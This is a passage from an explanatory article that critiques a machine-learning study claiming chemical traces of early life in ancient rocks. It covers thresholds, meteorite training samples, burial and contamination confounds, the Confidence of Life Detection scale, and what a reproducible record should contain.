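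Wong and colleagues also don't always follow their own rule. Their key findings include biological matter in a 3.51-billion-year-old rock from India, which scored 0.61 in Model 2 but isn't among the 11 samples that passed the rule. A fourth model, which looks for signs of photosynthesis, gave five samples from the 2.52-billion-year-old Gamohaan Formation scores between 0.54 and 0.58. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that these scores miss the threshold, but argue that together they suggest photosynthesis. The abstract presents the formation as evidence of photosynthesis without mentioning that its scores miss the threshold. If the threshold were applied strictly, the oldest such evidence would come from a 2.30-billion-year-old Canadian rock that scored 0.64.

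### Whether meteorites can stand in for lifeless rock

All of these ratios depend on the doubtful assumption that abiogenic matter in an old rock would look like the 77 abiogenic samples. Heat, pressure and water had altered all the ancient biogenic samples during long burial in the Earth's crust. The meteorites formed in space, and the laboratory products had never been buried. A model could therefore separate the two sets by detecting the effects of burial instead of traces of life. LifeTracer has the same weakness because it also compares meteorites with material from Earth.

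Model 3 classified all 42 uncertain rocks as biogenic. We would expect this result if they all contain biological matter, but also if the model had learned to recognise burial. Only buried abiogenic samples could separate the two explanations, and the collection has none that the team could label with confidence. Model 1 shows that a classifier that otherwise looks excellent can be badly wrong when one type of sample is missing.

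Heat makes the problem worse because it can make biological and non-biological samples look more alike. The three meteorites that Model 3 scored above 0.60 had all been heated by impacts. *Archean life detection* (2025), a conference abstract about the same work, reports that temperatures above 400 °C had destroyed most of the biological signal in charcoal and coal slag. This method is therefore poorly suited to strongly heated rocks, whatever their scores.

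Wong and colleagues acknowledge the lack of ancient abiogenic samples and say it is hard to be sure that any organic matter so old is abiogenic. They suggest making substitutes with Fischer–Tropsch reactions, which build hydrocarbons from carbon monoxide and hydrogen and may resemble what happens in some hot, deep rocks. It would help to heat these products with clay under pressure before analysing them, so that they also showed some of the effects of burial.

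The Josefsdal Chert may offer a better test. Meadows and colleagues note that one layer of it contains organic matter from meteorites, which is abiogenic and has shared the rock's whole history. Wong and colleagues also mention this layer, and are confident that the organic matter in their samples is not mainly meteoritic because the models' training data included meteorites. But those meteorites had not been through three billion years of burial. If the models classified material from the meteoritic layer as abiogenic and material from the surrounding layers as biogenic, burial could not explain the difference. Wong and colleagues analysed three samples of the chert, two of which passed the rule, but the main text of their paper doesn't say which layers the samples came from.

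Contamination can also make a rock look biological. Many samples showed two fatty acids that are common in fingerprints and in the coating of plastic sample bags. The team cut off the part of each record where these compounds appear, but some of their breakdown products remain in the part it kept. Wong and colleagues argue that contamination spread across all the groups does little harm, since it can't help a model tell them apart. Contamination that affects mainly one group, such as rocks collected and bagged in the same way, could still mislead a model. The team is running a follow-up study that adds known amounts of contaminants to training samples.

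### Agreement with fossils and isotopes

The best argument for the claim is that it agrees with earlier evidence. Fossils and carbon isotopes had already convinced most geologists that life existed well before 3.33 billion years ago. Robert Hazen, who led the team, told Thomas (2026), in *Interpreting Life's Earliest Chemical Traces*, that the results "merely support what paleontologists have long known" from other kinds of evidence. Tanai Cardona, who studies the origins of photosynthesis at Queen Mary University of London, told Chemistry World that the results add no new perspective on how photosynthesis evolved, but show that the method agrees with other approaches and can complement them.

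The agreement with isotopes is less independent than it looks, because Wong and colleagues used carbon isotopes, together with the geological setting and the amount of organic matter, to decide which ancient rocks to label biogenic for training. Living things take up the lighter form of carbon more readily, so biological matter contains less of the heavier form. If a lifeless process produced the light carbon in some of these rocks, their labels would be wrong, and the classifier would learn the same mistake. Fossils are a more independent check, and 24 of the training rocks contained well-established ones.

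A classifier's agreement with what experts already believe doesn't show that it would work where they don't know the answer. Samples of unknown origin can't validate it either, because nobody can check its answers. Anirudh Prabhu, one of the study's two first authors, told Scientific American that "our validation set included truly unknown samples", some of which scientists had debated for decades. The predictions for those samples are interesting, and they will test the classifier if other evidence settles the debates.

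There doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal, and the outside scientists whom journalists asked were mostly positive. Karen Lloyd, a biogeochemist at the University of Southern California, welcomed a method that doesn't depend on assumptions about life on Earth. Kah called the study a "magnificent effort". But according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Reveals Signs of Early Life in 3.3-Billion-Year-Old Rocks*, Kah also said that more varied training samples would improve the algorithm and reduce possible biases. The team has asked other scientists to contribute samples.

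Independent testing would be stronger evidence than outside comments. When the 2023 study came out, Emmanuelle Javaux, who was not involved in it, suggested in *Developing An AI Method Of Identifying Life On Other Worlds* that the method be tried on the oldest and most debated traces of life. The 2025 study does this, with Javaux as a co-author. The collaboration brought in expertise and samples, but it also means that a separate group has yet to repeat the work with its own rocks and instrument.

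### The Confidence of Life Detection scale

Astrobiologists have tried to agree on how to describe claims that are neither proved nor worthless. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale as a starting point for discussion. It has seven levels, and a result can move down as well as up. Green and colleagues designed it for life beyond Earth, but the Josefsdal Chert makes a useful exercise. The ratings in the last column are a rough judgement from the published evidence:

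| Level | Requirement | Josefsdal Chert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal known to come from biological activity | Met: the fragments resemble those of known biogenic samples |
| 2 | Contamination ruled out | Partly met: a contamination study is under way |
| 3 | Life shown or predicted to produce the signal in that environment | Probably met: other evidence points to microbes at that time |
| 4 | All known non-biological sources shown to be implausible there | Not met: no tests on buried abiogenic matter |
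| 5 | An additional, independent signal of life | Partly met: fossils and isotopes, though isotopes also shaped the training labels |
| 6 | Later observations rule out alternatives proposed after the announcement | Not yet |
| 7 | Independent follow-up finds biological behaviour that scientists had predicted | Not yet |

A generous reader could put the claim at Level 3. Green and colleagues also place the 1996 report of possible fossils and other traces of life in ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars, at that level. Most scientists now think those features are probably not signs of life. The case for life in the chert is much stronger overall because of other evidence from its time, which a Martian sample would lack. The comparison shows only how much work is left to reach Level 4, and a classifier trained on the wrong abiogenic samples is of little help with that work.

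Arthur and colleagues express Level 4 as a limit on the probability that a sample is lifeless but still shows the signal. This probability is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of samples that are lifeless. With a false positive rate of 4 percent, it would be 0.4 percent for old rocks on Earth if a tenth of them are lifeless, and nearly 4 percent on a planet where almost all samples are lifeless. The same classifier could therefore meet the limit on Earth but not on the other planet.

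Meadows and colleagues report that participants in a 2021 workshop preferred five questions to seven levels. Is the signal authentic? Has the team identified it correctly? Could something other than life have produced it? Would life be likely to produce it in that environment? Is there independent evidence? The participants wanted teams to be fairly certain about the first two before putting much effort into the rest. They also wanted scientists to test life as an explanation in its own right, instead of considering it only after all other explanations have failed. Wong, Cleaves and Andrea Corpolongo, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also helped write the workshop's report.

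When a discovery claim rests on a classifier, the question of whether the signal is authentic has to cover the classification as well as the spectrum. Even if the spectrum is clean and repeatable, its score can change when the developers retrain the model or add a new kind of sample.

The frameworks are also a reason for caution about using the method on Mars. Wong told Scientific American that it could run on a rover, with "no need to send samples home". Meadows and colleagues think that identifying an organic sign of life beyond doubt with only a rover's instruments will be very difficult and may be impossible. Green and colleagues expect the Perseverance rover's instruments to reach Level 3 at most, and samples returned to Earth to reach Level 6 or higher. A classifier on a rover would still be useful for choosing which samples to bring back.

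Neither framework is compulsory. According to NASA, the scale's creators hope that scientists will state in their papers where their results fall on it, but Wong and colleagues don't do so. The National Academies' *Communication of a Life Detection Result* (2022) found that the scale had not been widely adopted, and praised the workshop's questions as clear and valuable. It warned that a claim could stay at one level of the scale for years despite real progress, and that the public might lose interest. It also opposed making scientists submit discoveries to a special committee before publication, because this could stifle new ideas and disadvantage less established researchers.

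### The record a checker needs

If nobody vets a claim in advance, outsiders need enough information to check it afterwards. Green and colleagues want any report of possible life to cover measurement quality, contamination, non-biological sources, how plausible life is in that environment, and independent evidence. A report that relies on a classifier needs to cover several more items.

Wong and colleagues have publicly archived the data files for all 406 samples, which is more than most space missions could offer in their first months. Someone checking the claim would also want the part of each record that the team cut off, which could show contamination, and the results of runs with no sample in the instrument.

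Each label needs a record of who assigned it and on what evidence. Model 4 classified the outer tissue of a sea squirt as photosynthetic, which looked like an error until the team learned that algae often grow on sea squirts. It also classified a wasp's nest as photosynthetic, correctly, because wasps build with chewed wood. Both corrections are reasonable, but if a team rechecks only the labels that differ from the classifier's output, every correction will improve the classifier's score. Also rechecking a random selection of the labels that match would remove that bias.

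A version number for the model can settle questions about inconsistent scores. Wong and colleagues write that four Gamohaan samples scored between 0.65 and 0.69 in Model 2, but a table in their paper lists one of them at 0.711. They also report a Model 3 score of 0.32 for a Siberian rock, although Model 3 supposedly classified all its biogenic samples correctly. These discrepancies may be errors, or the scores may come from different runs. The team's code is public, so a reader could probably find out, but only by working out which version produced each score. Hystad (2025), in *Using Machine Learning for Biosignature Detection with Pyrolysis Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry Data*, labels the code for a related study as version 1.1.2 and dates it 7 June 2025.

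The record should also include the random seed, the number that determines which samples and features each tree uses. With 1,000 trees, rerunning the model with a different seed typically moves a score near 0.6 by about 0.015. One of the 11 selected rocks, from Western Australia, scored 0.617 in Model 2 and could easily drop below 0.60 in a rerun.

Calibration results should include separate reliability diagrams for old rocks, heated samples and laboratory products. Wong and colleagues report accuracy and the AUROC, neither of which measures calibration. The team could also leave one kind of abiogenic sample out of training at a time, such as all the formose products, and report how the model classifies those samples.

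Readers can't judge the successful samples without seeing the rejected ones. The 11 selected samples came from 42 candidates, and the other 31 belong in the record with their scores, along with any measurements the team discarded as faulty. The most useful fact missing from the main text about the Josefsdal Chert may be why its third sample didn't pass.

Fixing the threshold in advance would have prevented most of the doubts about the 0.60 rule. Before analysing the uncertain samples, a team can deposit a dated file that states the threshold, which models must agree, how many samples it will test and what result would count against the claim. The team can still explore the data afterwards, as long as it labels those findings as exploratory. The five Gamohaan scores just below 0.60 would then be a reason to collect more samples from that formation.

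A MOMA team could write such a file before landing, using spectra from the laboratory instrument to choose the threshold and the follow-up tests. The file would have to allow for changes, since the noise or the mass scale in the first Martian spectra may differ from the laboratory's. If so, the team could change the threshold and record the date, the reason and the scores it had already seen.
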